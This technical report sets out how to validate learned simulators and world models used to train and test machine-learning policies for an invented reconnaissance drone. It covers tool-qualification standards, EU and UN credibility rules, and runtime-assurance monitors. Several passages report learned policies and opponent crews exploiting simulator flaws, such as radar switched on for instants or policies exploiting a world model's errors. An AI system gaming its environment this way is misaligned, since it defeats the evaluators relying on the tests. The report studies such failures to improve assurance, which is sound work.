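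World models similarly get worse at tracking objects over time. When Xiaomi's researchers tested how well their model could outline a chosen object in later frames, the overlap with the true outline fell from 0.67 at the start to 0.55 after ten steps and 0.17 after 30. *Guiding End-to-End Driving Models with Endpoint-Constrained Trajectory Optimization* (2026) reports a related problem for policies, whose good scores on recorded data don't carry over to driving in a simulator that responds to their actions. Learned simulators also need to be tested with the policy in control.

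The May 2025 guidebook warns against two shortcuts for comparing long runs. The first is to compare averages or other summary statistics, which can match even when the flights took quite different courses. The second is to run many simulated flights and accept the simulator if one real flight falls within their spread. A noisier simulator passes this test more easily because its spread is wider.

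Some checks need no live data. With the engine off in still air, the simulated aircraft must lose energy. A weaker radar should never detect it from further away, and a truck hidden by a barn should still be there on the next pass. Testers can run thousands of these checks overnight, but the checks catch only violations that somebody thought to look for.

Testers should also give commands that ought to end in failure. *DreamTrue* (2026) found that a baseline world model tended to show robots completing tasks after failed grasps. Its own version cut the average error in success rates from 12.9 to 7.1 percentage points, measured against a physics simulator. Singh's simulators also erred toward success, almost never predicting a fall. For the aircraft, testers would fly straight at a hillside and check that the simulator shows a crash.

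Results from a learned simulator can vary by chance for two reasons. First, a world model usually generates images from random noise, so the same policy can succeed in one run and fail in the next from an identical start. Repeating each mission with several noise seeds measures that variation. Second, training starts from random values, so the contractor should train the surrogate several times on the same data and fly the same policy in each copy. Success rates of 81%, 80%, 82%, 64% and 80% would mean that the training data don't determine what happens in some situation the policy reaches. *ZYT-World* (2026), which describes another driving world model, lists repeatability among the requirements for this kind of evaluation. Fixing the noise seed makes a run repeatable but hides the variation between runs.

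### Putting an interval around a surrogate's prediction

Conformal prediction turns past errors into an interval with a known chance of containing the true value. It works with any model, because it uses only the model's predictions and the true values. The following example uses invented numbers for a surrogate that predicts the speed of the downdraft behind a ridge.

Analysts collect 19 measured downdrafts that nobody used to build the surrogate. For each, they record the size of the surrogate's error, and then they sort the errors. In metres per second, they are

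0.1, 0.1, 0.2, 0.2, 0.3, 0.3, 0.4, 0.4, 0.5, 0.5, 0.6, 0.7, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9, 1.0, 1.2, 1.5, 2.6.

For 90% coverage, they multiply 0.9 by the number of errors plus one (0.9 × 20 = 18) and take the 18th smallest error, 1.5. If the surrogate predicts a downdraft of 3.0 metres per second in a new case, the interval is 3.0 ± 1.5, or 1.5 to 4.5 metres per second.

If the new case comes from the same source as the other 19, its error is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 20 among the 20 errors. The error therefore has at least an 18 in 20 chance of being no larger than 1.5. The argument doesn't assume that the errors follow a bell curve or that the surrogate is accurate, though an inaccurate surrogate gets a wide interval.

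Small samples limit the confidence analysts can claim. With 19 errors, the limit is 95%, using the largest error to set the interval's width, and a 99% interval needs at least 99 errors. Moments within one flight aren't independent cases, so for a claim about whole flights analysts should take one number from each, such as its largest error. Forty live flights then support at most about 97.6% confidence.

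The main weakness is the assumption that the new case comes from the same source as the measurements, which a new policy can break. Suppose the 19 measurements come from a cautious policy's flights, and the new ridge-following policy spends 60% of its time in air where the error exceeds 1.5 metres per second half the time. If the error exceeds 1.5 only 5% of the time elsewhere, the interval misses in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 32% of cases, so its real coverage is 68%, not 90%. Even with the right policy, 90% is an average, which might combine 99% in calm air with 60% near ridges. Analysts can calibrate each region separately where they have enough data. If the "true" values came from the detailed airflow computation, the interval covers that computation's output, which may differ from the real wind.

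### How well world models predict real performance

*GigaWorld-1* (2026) defines a world model as a good evaluator if its results agree with real ones on the ranking of policies, their success rates and their risks. Most of the published evidence concerns ranking and comes from robots handling objects on tables.

Choromanski, Devin, Du and colleagues (2025) at Google DeepMind ran the broadest test, reported in *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator*. They adapted the video generator Veo 2 to predict four camera views from the first images and the robot's commanded positions. They then ran versions of a policy for a two-armed robot both in the video model and in reality, with more than 1,600 real trials in all. On 80 combinations of scene and instruction similar to the training data, the video model accurately predicted the ranking of eight versions but underestimated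 their success rates.

They also edited the starting images to add a new background, distracting toys or an unfamiliar object to pick up, and rebuilt those scenes in reality. For the strongest policy, the correlation between predicted and real success across these changes was 0.86, and the mean maximum rank violation was 0.06. Analysts compute the violation by finding, for each condition, the largest difference in real success between it and any condition the simulator ranked in the wrong order relative to it, then averaging these differences. Here they averaged only 6 percentage points.

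The video model also revealed dangerous behaviour. When told to grab a red block quickly, the simulated robot touched a person's hand, and when told to close a laptop, it shut the lid on a pair of scissors. The real robot did the same with props. This may be the most defensible use of a world model at present, because testers can check each failure live and a false alarm wastes only one test. But each run lasted only eight seconds, while the reconnaissance aircraft's mission was 150 times as long, and in one video an object appeared from nowhere.

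Other studies report even higher correlations. *RoboWorld* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.989 with a real-world leaderboard for eight policies, using about 100 hours on one high-end graphics chip. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (2026) reports 0.983 for six policies over 540 evaluations, but there the world model received each policy's sequence of commands instead of exchanging images and commands with it. If those commands came from the real session, they already reflected the policy's reactions to real events. Language models judged success in both studies, which adds another learned component to validate. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) sensibly checks its automated judge against human labels on 48 real episodes. It also reports that, in one setting, some world models reversed the real ranking of two policies.

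Xiaomi's researchers compared six versions of a driving policy in their world model and on the road. They report the same ranking in both, with correlations of −0.88 for hazardous lane changes and −0.84 for late braking. The correlations are presumably negative because one measure counts failures and the other rewards good driving. Six policies are too few to estimate the correlations precisely. If they were a random sample, a measured correlation of 0.88 would be compatible with a true one anywhere from about 0.24 to 0.99.

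Predicted success rates are less reliable than rankings. *PrimeSim* (2026) compared the success rates of eight policies in two world models with those in a conventional simulator. Its own model was off by 2.8 points on average. The other had a correlation of 0.91 but underrated the three best policies by 12.0, 12.7 and 18.3 points. A programme using the 15-point limit in the aircraft's evaluation statement would have to reject that second model. The direction of the error also varies. Choromanski and colleagues' predictions were too low, while both world models in *Persistent Robot World Models* (2026) made tasks easier than they really were, although that comparison used only five real attempts per policy and task.

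A good validation result also applies only to the model that was tested. In *Physical Canvas* (2026), changing how a world model's training was supervised raised its average correlation with real outcomes from 0.60 to 0.89. Training a policy inside the model could undo that agreement, because the policy would learn to exploit the model's errors. Xiaomi's team trains policies in its world model, and *X-World 1.6* (2026) describes one model used for both training and evaluation. Its evidence that the training helped is road testers' impressions. An accreditor should ask for the correlation measured on policies trained inside the model.

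Comparable public figures for defence simulators are hard to find. *Wholistic Credibility Assessment of Machine Learning-Based Surrogate Model in an Aerodynamics Application*, a related civilian conference paper, addresses the surrogate's credibility but not how well a policy's simulated results carry over to flight.

### Opponents with nobody to compare them to

Traffic models have a referent because researchers can film real traffic. For the reconnaissance aircraft, the learned opponent might be a simulated radar crew that decides when to switch on its radar and where to move. Nobody has recordings of a foreign crew fighting this aircraft, and exercises provide only friendly crews imitating one. Often the simulated crew learned by playing against the aircraft's policy, so it isn't modelled on any real people.

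Testers can still check parts of a simulated radar unit whose crew is a learned model. They can compare the radar's range and the time it takes to move with intelligence estimates. They can use logs to check whether the crew reacts faster than people can, or uses information that a real crew wouldn't have, such as the aircraft's exact position read straight from the simulator. They can also check whether the crew exploits flaws in the simulator. For example, if the simulated radar needs no time to warm up, the crew may learn to switch it on for a tenth of a second at a time, which will make the aircraft look worse than it is.

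Experts have to judge whether the learned crew behaves like the enemy, and expert judgment scores only 1 out of 9 on the guidebook's validation scale. Former air-defence officers could try to tell the crew's logs from those of human operators. If they failed, the crew would be humanlike but might still fight nothing like the actual enemy.

An agency can learn more by testing the policy against several opponents. In an invented example, the aircraft completes 86% of its missions against the crew that trained alongside it, 74% against a scripted crew, 69% against human operators at consoles, and 51% against a new crew trained specifically to beat the frozen policy. The 86% is the least informative, because the policy had half a million flights to learn that crew's habits. The 51% is probably pessimistic, since a real enemy can't practise against the policy at will, but it isn't a guaranteed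 minimum, because a crew with more training might find a better tactic.

On this evidence, the agency could reasonably accredit the learned crews for finding tactics that defeat the aircraft, because human operators can try each tactic against the real aircraft on a range. It couldn't accredit them for predicting a success rate in war. If the acquisition official needs a rate, the agency can report the results against each opponent separately and say that nobody knows which opponent the enemy will resemble.

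## What avionics and automotive tool qualification offers

Department of Defense Instruction 5000.61 calls for balancing the effort of accreditation against the importance and risk of the decision, but it gives no scale for doing so. Civil aviation and the car industry have scales for a similar problem. Their engineers use software tools that write or check other software, and before relying on a tool's output they must show that the tool is trustworthy, a process called tool qualification.

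Both industries match the assurance a tool needs to the harm its undetected errors could do. A program that draws diagrams for a report needs none, while a program that writes flight-control code needs almost as much scrutiny as the code itself. LDRA's *DO-330 Test tool qualification for aerospace applications* quotes the main avionics software standard, DO-178C, which calls for a qualified tool to provide confidence "at least equivalent" to that of the work it replaces. By that measure, the reconnaissance aircraft's 5,000 simulated missions should be as trustworthy as the live missions they replace.

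### Five levels in avionics

*Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), a circular from the US Federal Aviation Administration, describes DO-178C as one acceptable way to show that aircraft software complies with the rules. Safety engineers first give each piece of software a level, from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to D, where the effects would be minor. A companion standard, DO-330, covers tool qualification.

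Companies have to qualify a tool when they rely on its output without checking it, according to Rapita Systems, which sells testing tools. DO-178C has three criteria for how such a tool can do harm:

- **Criterion 1.** The tool's output becomes part of the airborne software, so the tool could insert an error. A program that generates flight code is an example.
- **Criterion 2.** The tool checks software and could miss an error, and engineers also use its results to justify dropping or reducing other work besides the check that the tool automates.
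- **Criterion 3.** The tool could miss an error, but engineers claim credit only for the check it automates. An example is a program that checks whether source code follows the coding rules.

The criterion and the software level together give a tool qualification level (TQL), from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5:

| | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Criterion 1 | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
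| Criterion 2 | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Criterion 3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

The previous version of the standard put all checking tools in one category. Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, explains why the new one treats criterion 2 more strictly. Avionics developers run several checks on software so that one can catch what another misses, and a tool used to justify skipping a check removes part of that protection. If an older checking tool now needs TQL-4, the FAA expects its user to qualify it again.

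### Three levels in cars

ISO 26262, the functional-safety standard for road vehicles, covers tools in its part 8. Engineers classify each use of a tool partly by its tool impact. They choose TI1 if they can argue that a malfunctioning tool could neither introduce an error into a safety-related part nor fail to detect one there, and TI2 otherwise.

The other question is error detection. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 essentials ensuring confidence in your software tools* defines TD1 as high confidence that some measure will prevent or catch a malfunction and its erroneous output, TD2 as medium confidence, and TD3 as everything else. The answers give a tool confidence level (TCL):

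| | TD1 | TD2 | TD3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| TI1 | TCL1 | TCL1 | TCL1 |
| TI2 | TCL1 | TCL2 | TCL3 |

Siemens explains that tools rated TCL2 or TCL3 require qualification, while those rated TCL1 do not. The choice of method depends on the TCL and the safety rating of the vehicle function, according to Embitel, an engineering company. The standard offers four methods: showing that the tool has worked well in past use, assessing how its makers developed it, validating it, or developing it to a safety standard.

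Under ISO 26262, a tool's confidence level can change even if the tool doesn't, because it depends partly on how engineers check the tool's output. Those checks also help determine whether a tool needs to be qualified under DO-178C, but only ISO 26262 grades them.

### Levels for the aircraft's two simulators

Suppose a safety assessment puts the invented aircraft's manoeuvre policy at level B, because a crash could kill a few people on the ground.

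The training simulator resembles a code generator because the learning algorithm builds the policy from the simulator's readings and rewards. The simulator and algorithm together fit criterion 1 and need TQL-2. The evaluation simulator can't put anything into the aircraft, but it can fail to reveal a fault. If the test agency also uses the simulated missions to justify skipping other work, such as a separate study of terrain clearance, criterion 2 applies and the simulator needs TQL-4. A contractor could argue for criterion 3 and TQL-5 if the missions count only as mission tests.

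In the automotive scheme, both simulators are TI2, so their tool confidence levels (TCLs) depend on what would catch their errors. An evaluation simulator built by another team and 40 live flights could catch errors in the training simulator. The flights would probably expose a policy that loses one aircraft in 20, but not one that loses one in 100. Medium confidence in detecting errors is therefore defensible for common faults, which gives TCL2, but not for rare ones, which get TCL3. Hardly anything would catch an error in how the evaluation simulator models dense air defences before the aircraft met real ones, so that simulator gets TCL3.

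| Simulator | Avionics | Automotive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training | Criterion 1, TQL-2 | TI2 with TD2 or TD3, so TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Evaluation | Criterion 2, TQL-4 | TI2 with TD3, so TCL3 |

The avionics scheme is stricter with the training simulator than with the evaluation simulator, while the automotive scheme is at least as strict with the evaluation simulator as with the training one. The avionics approach makes sense for ordinary software, because a generator's error goes straight into the aircraft, whereas a checker's error does harm only if the software already contains a fault for it to miss, and the two errors seldom coincide. But an error shared by both simulators, such as the missing turbulence, will put a fault into the aircraft and also hide it from the evaluation. The automotive approach therefore suits the aircraft better, at least until the programme has shown that the simulators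 have different errors.

Under the automotive scheme, a programme can also benefit from improving its later tests. About 230 live flights would give a 90% chance of seeing at least one loss from a policy that loses one aircraft per 100 flights, which might justify a lower level for the training simulator. A monitor that overrides the policy near terrain might also count as a measure that catches errors.

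At TQL-4, according to Pothon, the developer must write requirements that describe everything the tool does, add detail about its architecture, and verify that the tool meets those requirements. At TQL-2 the developer must also verify that it has correctly identified the outside software the tool calls, which for the training simulator would presumably include a bought-in physics engine. At every level, the tool's user states what it needs from the tool and tests it in the setting where it will run. For the evaluation simulator the user is the test agency, so its statement of intended use would cover much of this.

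Aircraft makers generally don't qualify their compilers, the programs that turn source code into machine instructions, because they test the compiled program thoroughly against its requirements. This practice partly supports a contractor who argues that its training simulator, like a compiler, doesn't need qualification. But testing can replace compiler qualification only because each part of the program traces to a written requirement and testers can measure which parts their tests have run. Nobody can say which requirement a particular parameter of a neural network implements. A single flight may also use every parameter, so measured test coverage would reach 100% after one flight and mean almost nothing.

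### What tool qualification doesn't check

Tool qualification mostly compares a tool with its own requirements. DO-330 includes a validation step, but Pothon describes it as checking that the user's requirements are complete and that the tool meets the needs of the software project. If the contractor's requirements call for a steady wind of up to 20 metres per second, a simulator that produces one can pass, even at TQL-1, and the policy can still learn to fly 20 metres from ridges. The lack of a comparison with the real world is harmless for a tool that checks coding rules, because people wrote the rules and the tool has nothing else to match.

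The automotive scheme has the same weakness, because its error-detection grades cover only malfunctions, and a simulator that models calm air behind ridges is working as designed. An engineer could honestly report that a malfunction is very likely to be caught, choose TD1 and arrive at TCL1, which requires no qualification.

Qualification also suits tools that give the same output for the same input. A code checker that rejects a faulty file today should reject the same file tomorrow, so a set of test files is good evidence about later use. Training, however, produces a different policy each time. If a contractor trained 20 policies and none of them hugged the ridges, it could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 14% of training runs would produce one that did. Fixing the random seed reduces this variation, but graphics chips can still add numbers in a different order, which changes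 the rounding. The variation matters most when a contractor cites the simulator's qualification to justify testing the next policy less.

Past use is one of the four methods in ISO 26262 for qualifying a tool. It is weaker evidence for a simulator than for most tools, because a learning algorithm reaches parts of the simulator that earlier users never did.

Automated test equipment may be the closest published parallel to an evaluation simulator. *Impact of DO-178C on Software Tool Qualification* (Bhagat and Jingar, 2013) compares qualifying in-house test equipment under the old and new avionics rules, and explores how a company can reuse a qualified tool by analysing what has changed. Engineers can check the electrical signals that test equipment sends with a calibrated meter, but to check a simulator's model of the air behind a ridge they need live flights or instruments on a mast, and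 DO-330 doesn't require either.

### Europe's credibility assessment

European Union law calls for comparing simulations with the real world. Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which sets the approval rules for the driving systems of fully automated vehicles, includes rules on the "virtual toolchain", the set of simulation tools that a manufacturer uses to validate the driving system. It defines validation almost exactly as the US Department of Defense does.

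The manufacturer first judges how critical each simulation tool is, using a method derived from ISO 26262. The judgment is based on the consequences for human safety and how much the simulated results influence the driving system. Depending on how critical the tool is, it needs a full credibility assessment, needs one only if the assessor asks for it, or needs none.

Next, during verification, the manufacturer tests the code, estimates numerical errors, and searches widely for combinations of input settings that make the simulation unstable or unrealistic. That search could expose some of the artifacts that learned policies exploit, but probably not the calm air over the ridges, because calm air looks realistic.

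To validate the simulation, the manufacturer sets measures and thresholds in advance, chooses scenarios that cover as many of the operating conditions as possible, and compares simulated results with real ones. It can validate single parts, such as the camera model, or the whole toolchain. It must also explain why the remaining difference between simulation and reality is acceptable for the test's purpose.

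Finally, the manufacturer estimates the uncertainty in the model's inputs, parameters and structure, and carries all three through to the results. It should distinguish uncertainty due to chance from uncertainty due to lack of knowledge, and add a safety margin where the total requires one. For models with random elements, it must measure how much the results vary and be able to rerun any case exactly. Both requirements would apply to a world model that generates images from random noise.

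The outcome is an "envelope" within which the manufacturer may use the simulation, much like an accreditation limited to part of an operating range. The approval authority reviews the manufacturer's documents and may run its own physical tests. It cannot approve a vehicle on simulation alone, and must conduct or witness real tests of manoeuvres such as lane keeping and collision avoidance.

This is the best model of the three for the aircraft's evaluation simulator, and most of it would fit into the validation plan that Manual 5000.102 already requires. But it has gaps that matter for learned systems. The rules cover only simulations that validate a driving system, not those that trained it, which is the same gap as in the American manual. The scenarios must cover the vehicle's operating conditions, but need not do so in proportion to the time the system spends in each. The manufacturer must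 also choose enough scenarios that the simulation will perform "in the same manner" outside them, which no finite set can guarantee for a renderer or traffic model that learned from data.

The demand for real tests is also easier to meet for cars. An authority can put a dummy pedestrian in front of a car on a test track, but no test range can reproduce the air defences that led the test agency to use simulation.

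The scheme has had little use at scale so far. Since 2022, EU rules have limited most approvals of driverless vehicles to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type per year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) prepares for approvals without a limit on numbers, starting with cars that park themselves at up to 30 kilometres per hour, and leaves the credibility rules unchanged.

### The United Nations rules of June 2026

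Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that the UN's World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations adopted the first international regulation for fully driverless systems on 24 June 2026. Manufacturers must make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. Their test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria, according to UN News (2026).

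The rules come in two forms, a regulation for countries that approve vehicles before sale and a global technical regulation that other countries can also adopt. The technical regulation combines virtual, track and real-world testing, according to *ADS* (2026) on GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle rules. The American representative said that the United States would publish the draft for public comment. A June GlobalAutoRegs entry lists a proposed amendment that would require manufacturers to document the scope and limitations of each simulation toolchain. The contractor's wind model would fail this modest requirement only if somebody had noticed that it left out turbulence.

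Regulators are still working out how much evidence is enough. The document that explains how to apply the rules was a draft in the spring, with a revision due in September 2026 (GlobalAutoRegs, *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation and UN*, 2026). France reported that participants in a May workshop on extending virtual testing to other vehicle rules had yet to agree on credibility levels, uncertainties, safety margins and the skills auditors need (GlobalAutoRegs, *Introduction of Virtual Testing*, 2026). The car industry therefore has no settled number for an accreditor to copy, such as how closely simulated and real braking distances must agree.

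### Machine learning in civil aircraft

The avionics standards were written for software that people design. The FAA recognises supplements to DO-178C for model-based development, object-oriented programming and formal methods, which use mathematical proof, but none for machine learning. The European equivalent, EASA's *AMC 20-115D Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12 and RTCA DO-178*, relies on the same supplements.

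SAE International, a standards body, has worked on ARP6983, a separate standard for machine learning in aircraft, and EASA has developed its own machine-learning guidance. Learned models lack the link between each piece of code and a written requirement, so any such guidance has to provide a substitute, and the natural one is evidence about the training data. The aircraft's detector would need evidence about photographs and rendered images. The manoeuvre policy's training data all come from the simulator, so a standard that covered the data properly would also have to cover the simulator's accuracy.

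### Adapting the schemes for defence

DO-330's drafters wanted other industries to borrow it. Pothon says an industry must declare that DO-330 applies, define its own criteria for when a tool needs qualification, and decide which qualification level each criterion leads to. A military department could do this in its own rules under Instruction 5000.61. It could also adopt the automotive idea of grading a simulator by what checks would catch its errors, and the European list of evidence for comparing a simulator with reality.

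Under the avionics rules, contractors would have to analyse the impact of every change to a qualified training simulator, and they could reasonably object to the cost. A department could avoid most of that cost by qualifying the process for making changes within approved ranges, as the aircraft's training statement does.

Suppliers may also refuse to hand over the development records that a strict level requires. For off-the-shelf tools, DO-330 allows the user to supply the missing evidence. If a criterion 2 tool falls short of TQL-4, the user can instead qualify it at TQL-5 and claim credit only for the check that the tool performs directly. For a query-only simulator, the TQL-5 option would mean accepting its simulated missions as mission tests but not as a reason to cut anything else.

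A more serious objection is that officials may mistake a tool qualification level for a measure of realism. "TQL-2" on a cover page looks like a high grade, and an official could easily take it to mean that the simulated wind is accurate. Any defence version of the scheme would have to report the level and the comparison with live data separately.

The severity scales also need changing, because civil standards grade software by the harm a failure could do to people in or near the vehicle. If the reconnaissance aircraft's detector misses a column of tanks, a civil assessor might put the detector at level D because the aircraft itself is unharmed. A military scale should probably assign a stricter level, because the miss could endanger soldiers who rely on the aircraft's photographs.

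## Using runtime assurance to lower what the training simulator must prove

The automotive scheme requires less evidence for a tool if something downstream would catch its errors. On the reconnaissance aircraft, runtime assurance could provide that safeguard. It pairs a learned controller with a monitor that switches to a trusted backup when a safety limit is near. If the policy commanded a pass 20 metres from a ridge, the backup would take over before the aircraft got that close. The contractor could then argue that its training simulator doesn't have to model the air there accurately.

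This argument is good for crashes into hills, provided somebody validates the monitor and the backup instead. It does nothing for the photographs.

### How the monitor takes control

Hobbs, Mote and colleagues (2021), in *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, describe the basic design. On the invented aircraft, this cycle would run ten times a second:

1. The learned policy reads the instruments and proposes a command.
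2. The monitor predicts where that command would put the aircraft a moment later, and whether the backup could still keep the aircraft within its limits from there.
3. If so, the switch passes on the policy's command unchanged. If not, it sends the backup's command.
4. The backup flies a simple manoeuvre that engineers have tested thoroughly, such as levelling the wings and climbing, until the monitor returns control to the policy.

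The monitor has to act before the aircraft reaches the limit. As Hobbs and colleagues point out, a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles per hour hasn't hit anything yet, but no driver could stop it in time.

Suppose the limit is 100 metres from terrain and the aircraft is closing on a hillside at 20 metres per second. The backup can cut the closing speed by 5 metres per second every second, after a delay of 0.3 seconds. It therefore needs

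20 × 0.3 + 20² ÷ (2 × 5) = 6 + 40 = 46 metres,

and the monitor must switch when the aircraft is 146 metres away. At a closing speed of 30 metres per second, the switching distance is 199 metres.

This calculation depends on the backup's braking, but not on the policy or its training simulator. If sinking air behind the ridge cuts the braking from 5 to 3 metres per second squared, the aircraft will need 73 metres to stop instead of 46 and will come within 73 metres of the hill. At the higher closing speed, it will come within 40 metres, where violent turbulence could destroy it. Engineers can put the weaker braking into the switching rule, but the monitor will then switch to the backup at 173 metres, or 259 at the higher speed, and the aircraft will lose more of the cover from radar that hills provide.

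### Switching and filtering

The method above is simplex switching, in which either the policy or the backup has full control. The main alternative is a filter that changes the policy's command as little as safety allows. Many of these filters use a control barrier function, a formula for how much room the aircraft has left. For the hillside, ignoring the delay, the room is

h = d − 100 − v² ÷ (2 × 5),

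where d is the distance to the terrain and v the closing speed. The filter lets h shrink, but more slowly as less of it remains:

dh/dt ≥ −αh.

Engineers choose the constant α. At 160 metres and 20 metres per second, h is 20 metres. If α is 0.5 per second, h may shrink by at most 0.5 × 20 = 10 metres per second. Braking at u makes h shrink at 20 − 4u metres per second, so u must be at least 2.5 metres per second squared. If the policy commands no braking, the filter applies 2.5, and if the policy commands 4, the filter leaves the command unchanged. Simplex switching would do nothing until 140 metres and then apply full braking of 5.

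Sources disagree about which of the two methods is prone to chattering. Hobbs and colleagues warn that simplex designs can chatter, meaning that they flip rapidly between controllers, and credit filters with smooth corrections. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) instead lists chattering as a problem of barrier-function filters, along with the computing they need in flight, and favours simplex switching where computing power and time are short. An accreditor shouldn't assume that either method is free of chatter. Simplex switching has one practical advantage for testers, who can fly its backup manoeuvre on its own.

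A monitor can use a formula engineers worked out beforehand, or it can simulate the backup's flight path on board at every step. The onboard simulation suits complicated aircraft and changing surroundings, but its predictions become more sensitive to errors the further ahead they extend. It is also another simulator, so if its flight model leaves out the turbulence behind ridges, as the training simulator did, the monitor will approve recoveries that the real aircraft can't complete.

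### The argument for a cruder simulator

In a footnote to the simulation section of the February 2025 guidebook, the Department of Defense notes that a design with a monitor "may permit high-fidelity" simulation of the monitor and a lower-fidelity simulation of the learned part. The department gives no evidence for this and doesn't say how much lower the fidelity could be. The footnote concerns simulations used for testing, but a contractor could apply the same reasoning to training.

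The reasoning depends on a claim that the aircraft stays safe whatever the policy commands. Hobbs and colleagues support this for a properly verified monitor, but they write that the guarantee is invalid when the real system deviates significantly from the model behind the monitor. Runtime assurance therefore reduces the safety evidence needed from the training simulator, but it requires more evidence about things such as how the aircraft responds to the backup near the limit, how the wind behaves there, and how long the switch takes.

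The evidence must also cover every condition in which the monitor might hand control to the backup. A backup that recovers well from level flight may fail from a steep bank, and the policy determines which of these states the backup must recover from. A monitor that is supposed to work with any policy needs evidence for every handover state it allows, which is more states than a single policy would visit. That evidence remains valid when the contractor retrains the policy, unlike measurements taken only in the states the old policy visited.

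Testers can collect this evidence efficiently because they don't need the learned policy. If an ordinary autopilot flies ten recoveries on each of ten flights and none crosses the limit, testers can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of recoveries in those conditions would cross it. The policy's behaviour still matters because it determines how often the backup has to work. A 3% failure rate would affect about 6% of missions if the policy triggered the backup twice per mission, and 26% if it did so ten times.

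A monitor can also help testers validate the simulator. The Department of Defense says in its September 2025 guidebook that runtime assurance permits more aggressive exploratory testing. Testers could begin with a limit of 300 metres, then lower it in stages as they compare the recorded flights with the simulator's predictions.

The terrain monitor does not make the policy better at its mission. The ridge-following policy spends 60% of its simulated time within 60 metres of the ground, well below a 100-metre limit. If the contractor adds the monitor after training, the aircraft will probably survive, but the backup will interrupt most of the flight and the policy may photograph very little. The monitor also cannot correct a policy that learned from simulated radars with too short a range. The contractor can therefore use a cruder model of the air near hills in the training simulator, but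 not of radar, fuel or the camera's view. The evaluation simulator has to represent all four accurately, along with the monitor's interruptions.

The monitor also adds work. The Department of Defense expects testers to check that it detects in real time when the learned model is undependable, that switching works in both directions, that the backup performs adequately, and that the parts don't produce harmful behaviour together. Testers must also check the power and cooling and, where a person is the backup, whether that person can respond in time. A programme could put more effort into these checks than it saves on the wind model.

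### Evidence from the F-16

The best-known flying example of runtime assurance is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16. Hobbs and colleagues describe how a student pilot passed out during a hard turn over Arizona in May 2016. His aircraft dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The system rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

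Its designers ranked "do no harm" first, "do not interfere" second and "prevent collisions" third. They based their definition of a nuisance on a 1995 study in which pilots flew at the ground and pulled up when they felt they had to. A recovery counts as nuisance-free if it starts with less than 1.5 seconds left to avoid the ground, by which time an alert pilot would already have acted.

The F-16's automatic ground-collision avoidance system is good evidence that a simple monitor and backup can work on a fast aircraft. But pilots rarely fly towards the ground by mistake, while a policy that earns reward near hills may reach the monitor's limit on every mission. The F-16's record is therefore weak evidence about a backup that has to work several times an hour. DARPA's X-62A flights relied on safety pilots as a backup, and they can respond to dangers that nobody wrote into a monitor.

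### A civil standard

Civil drone makers have a standard for this design, ASTM International's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (F3269-21, 2021). It covers aircraft that contain a "complex function", meaning any component that hasn't gone through accepted aerospace design practices. A learned policy fits this description.

The trusted parts are the safety monitor, the switch, one or more recovery functions and an input manager that checks incoming data. Each must reach the assurance level required by the aircraft's safety assessment, so the invented aircraft's monitor would probably need level B software even though its policy would not. The standard distinguishes the bound that the aircraft must never cross (100 metres in the hillside example) from the threshold at which the monitor acts (146 metres). Crossing the bound counts as a failure of the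 whole runtime assurance system.

Under ASTM's definition, a runtime assurance system covers only the conditions in which both the monitor and a recovery function work. If the monitor's terrain map includes the whole country but the recovery function works only below 70 metres per second, a faster dive is outside the coverage. An accreditor should not relax the training simulator's requirements for conditions outside the coverage.

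ASTM presents the design as a way to use components whose source code or engineering records are unavailable, and to update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Both would help a programme that buys a policy from a company that won't open its simulator to inspection. But the standard addresses keeping the aircraft in a safe state, so the programme would still need evidence that the policy can do the job. A military department would also have to decide to adopt the standard, which ASTM wrote with civil approval of uncrewed aircraft in mind.

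### How a monitored aircraft can still fail

The monitor may receive wrong information. If the navigation system places the aircraft 50 metres further from the hill than it is, the monitor will switch 50 metres too late. ASTM's input manager is supposed to catch some of these errors by checking whether independent measurements agree with each other and with known models of behaviour. Auto GCAS has similar checks, partly because a faulty navigation unit could otherwise make the aircraft roll upside down and pull towards the ground. Auto GCAS stays off when a subsystem it relies on has failed, which avoids a harmful recovery but leaves the aircraft unprotected. On an uncrewed aircraft, the same fault could feed the policy wrong data and disable its monitor at the same time.

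A monitor also can't enforce a limit that nobody wrote. The 100-metre limit happens to keep the aircraft out of turbulence that the contractor's engineers didn't know about. A 10-metre limit, chosen only to prevent collisions, would still let the policy fly 20 metres from the ridge. A useful limit is hard to write for the detector, because a missed truck doesn't put the aircraft in an unusual position.

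The Department of Defense suggests some monitor checks that don't need a physical limit, such as whether the current state was rare or unknown during learning. That check would catch many surprises but not the ridges, because the policy spent most of its training there. The department's September guidebook describes runtime assurance as a deterministic "wrapper" but also allows machine learning in the part that detects anomalies. A learned monitor would need the same kind of validation as the policy, which defeats much of the purpose of using one.

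Frequent interventions can ruin the mission even when every recovery works. If the monitor returns control as soon as the aircraft is safe, the ridge-following policy will turn straight back towards the hill, and the policy and the backup may swap control several times a second. Engineers can prevent this by making the backup hold control until the aircraft is, say, 300 metres from terrain, but the climb may expose the aircraft to the radar it was hiding from. Hobbs and colleagues describe the general problem of conflicting limits, as when avoiding the ground would take an aircraft across a boundary it must not cross.

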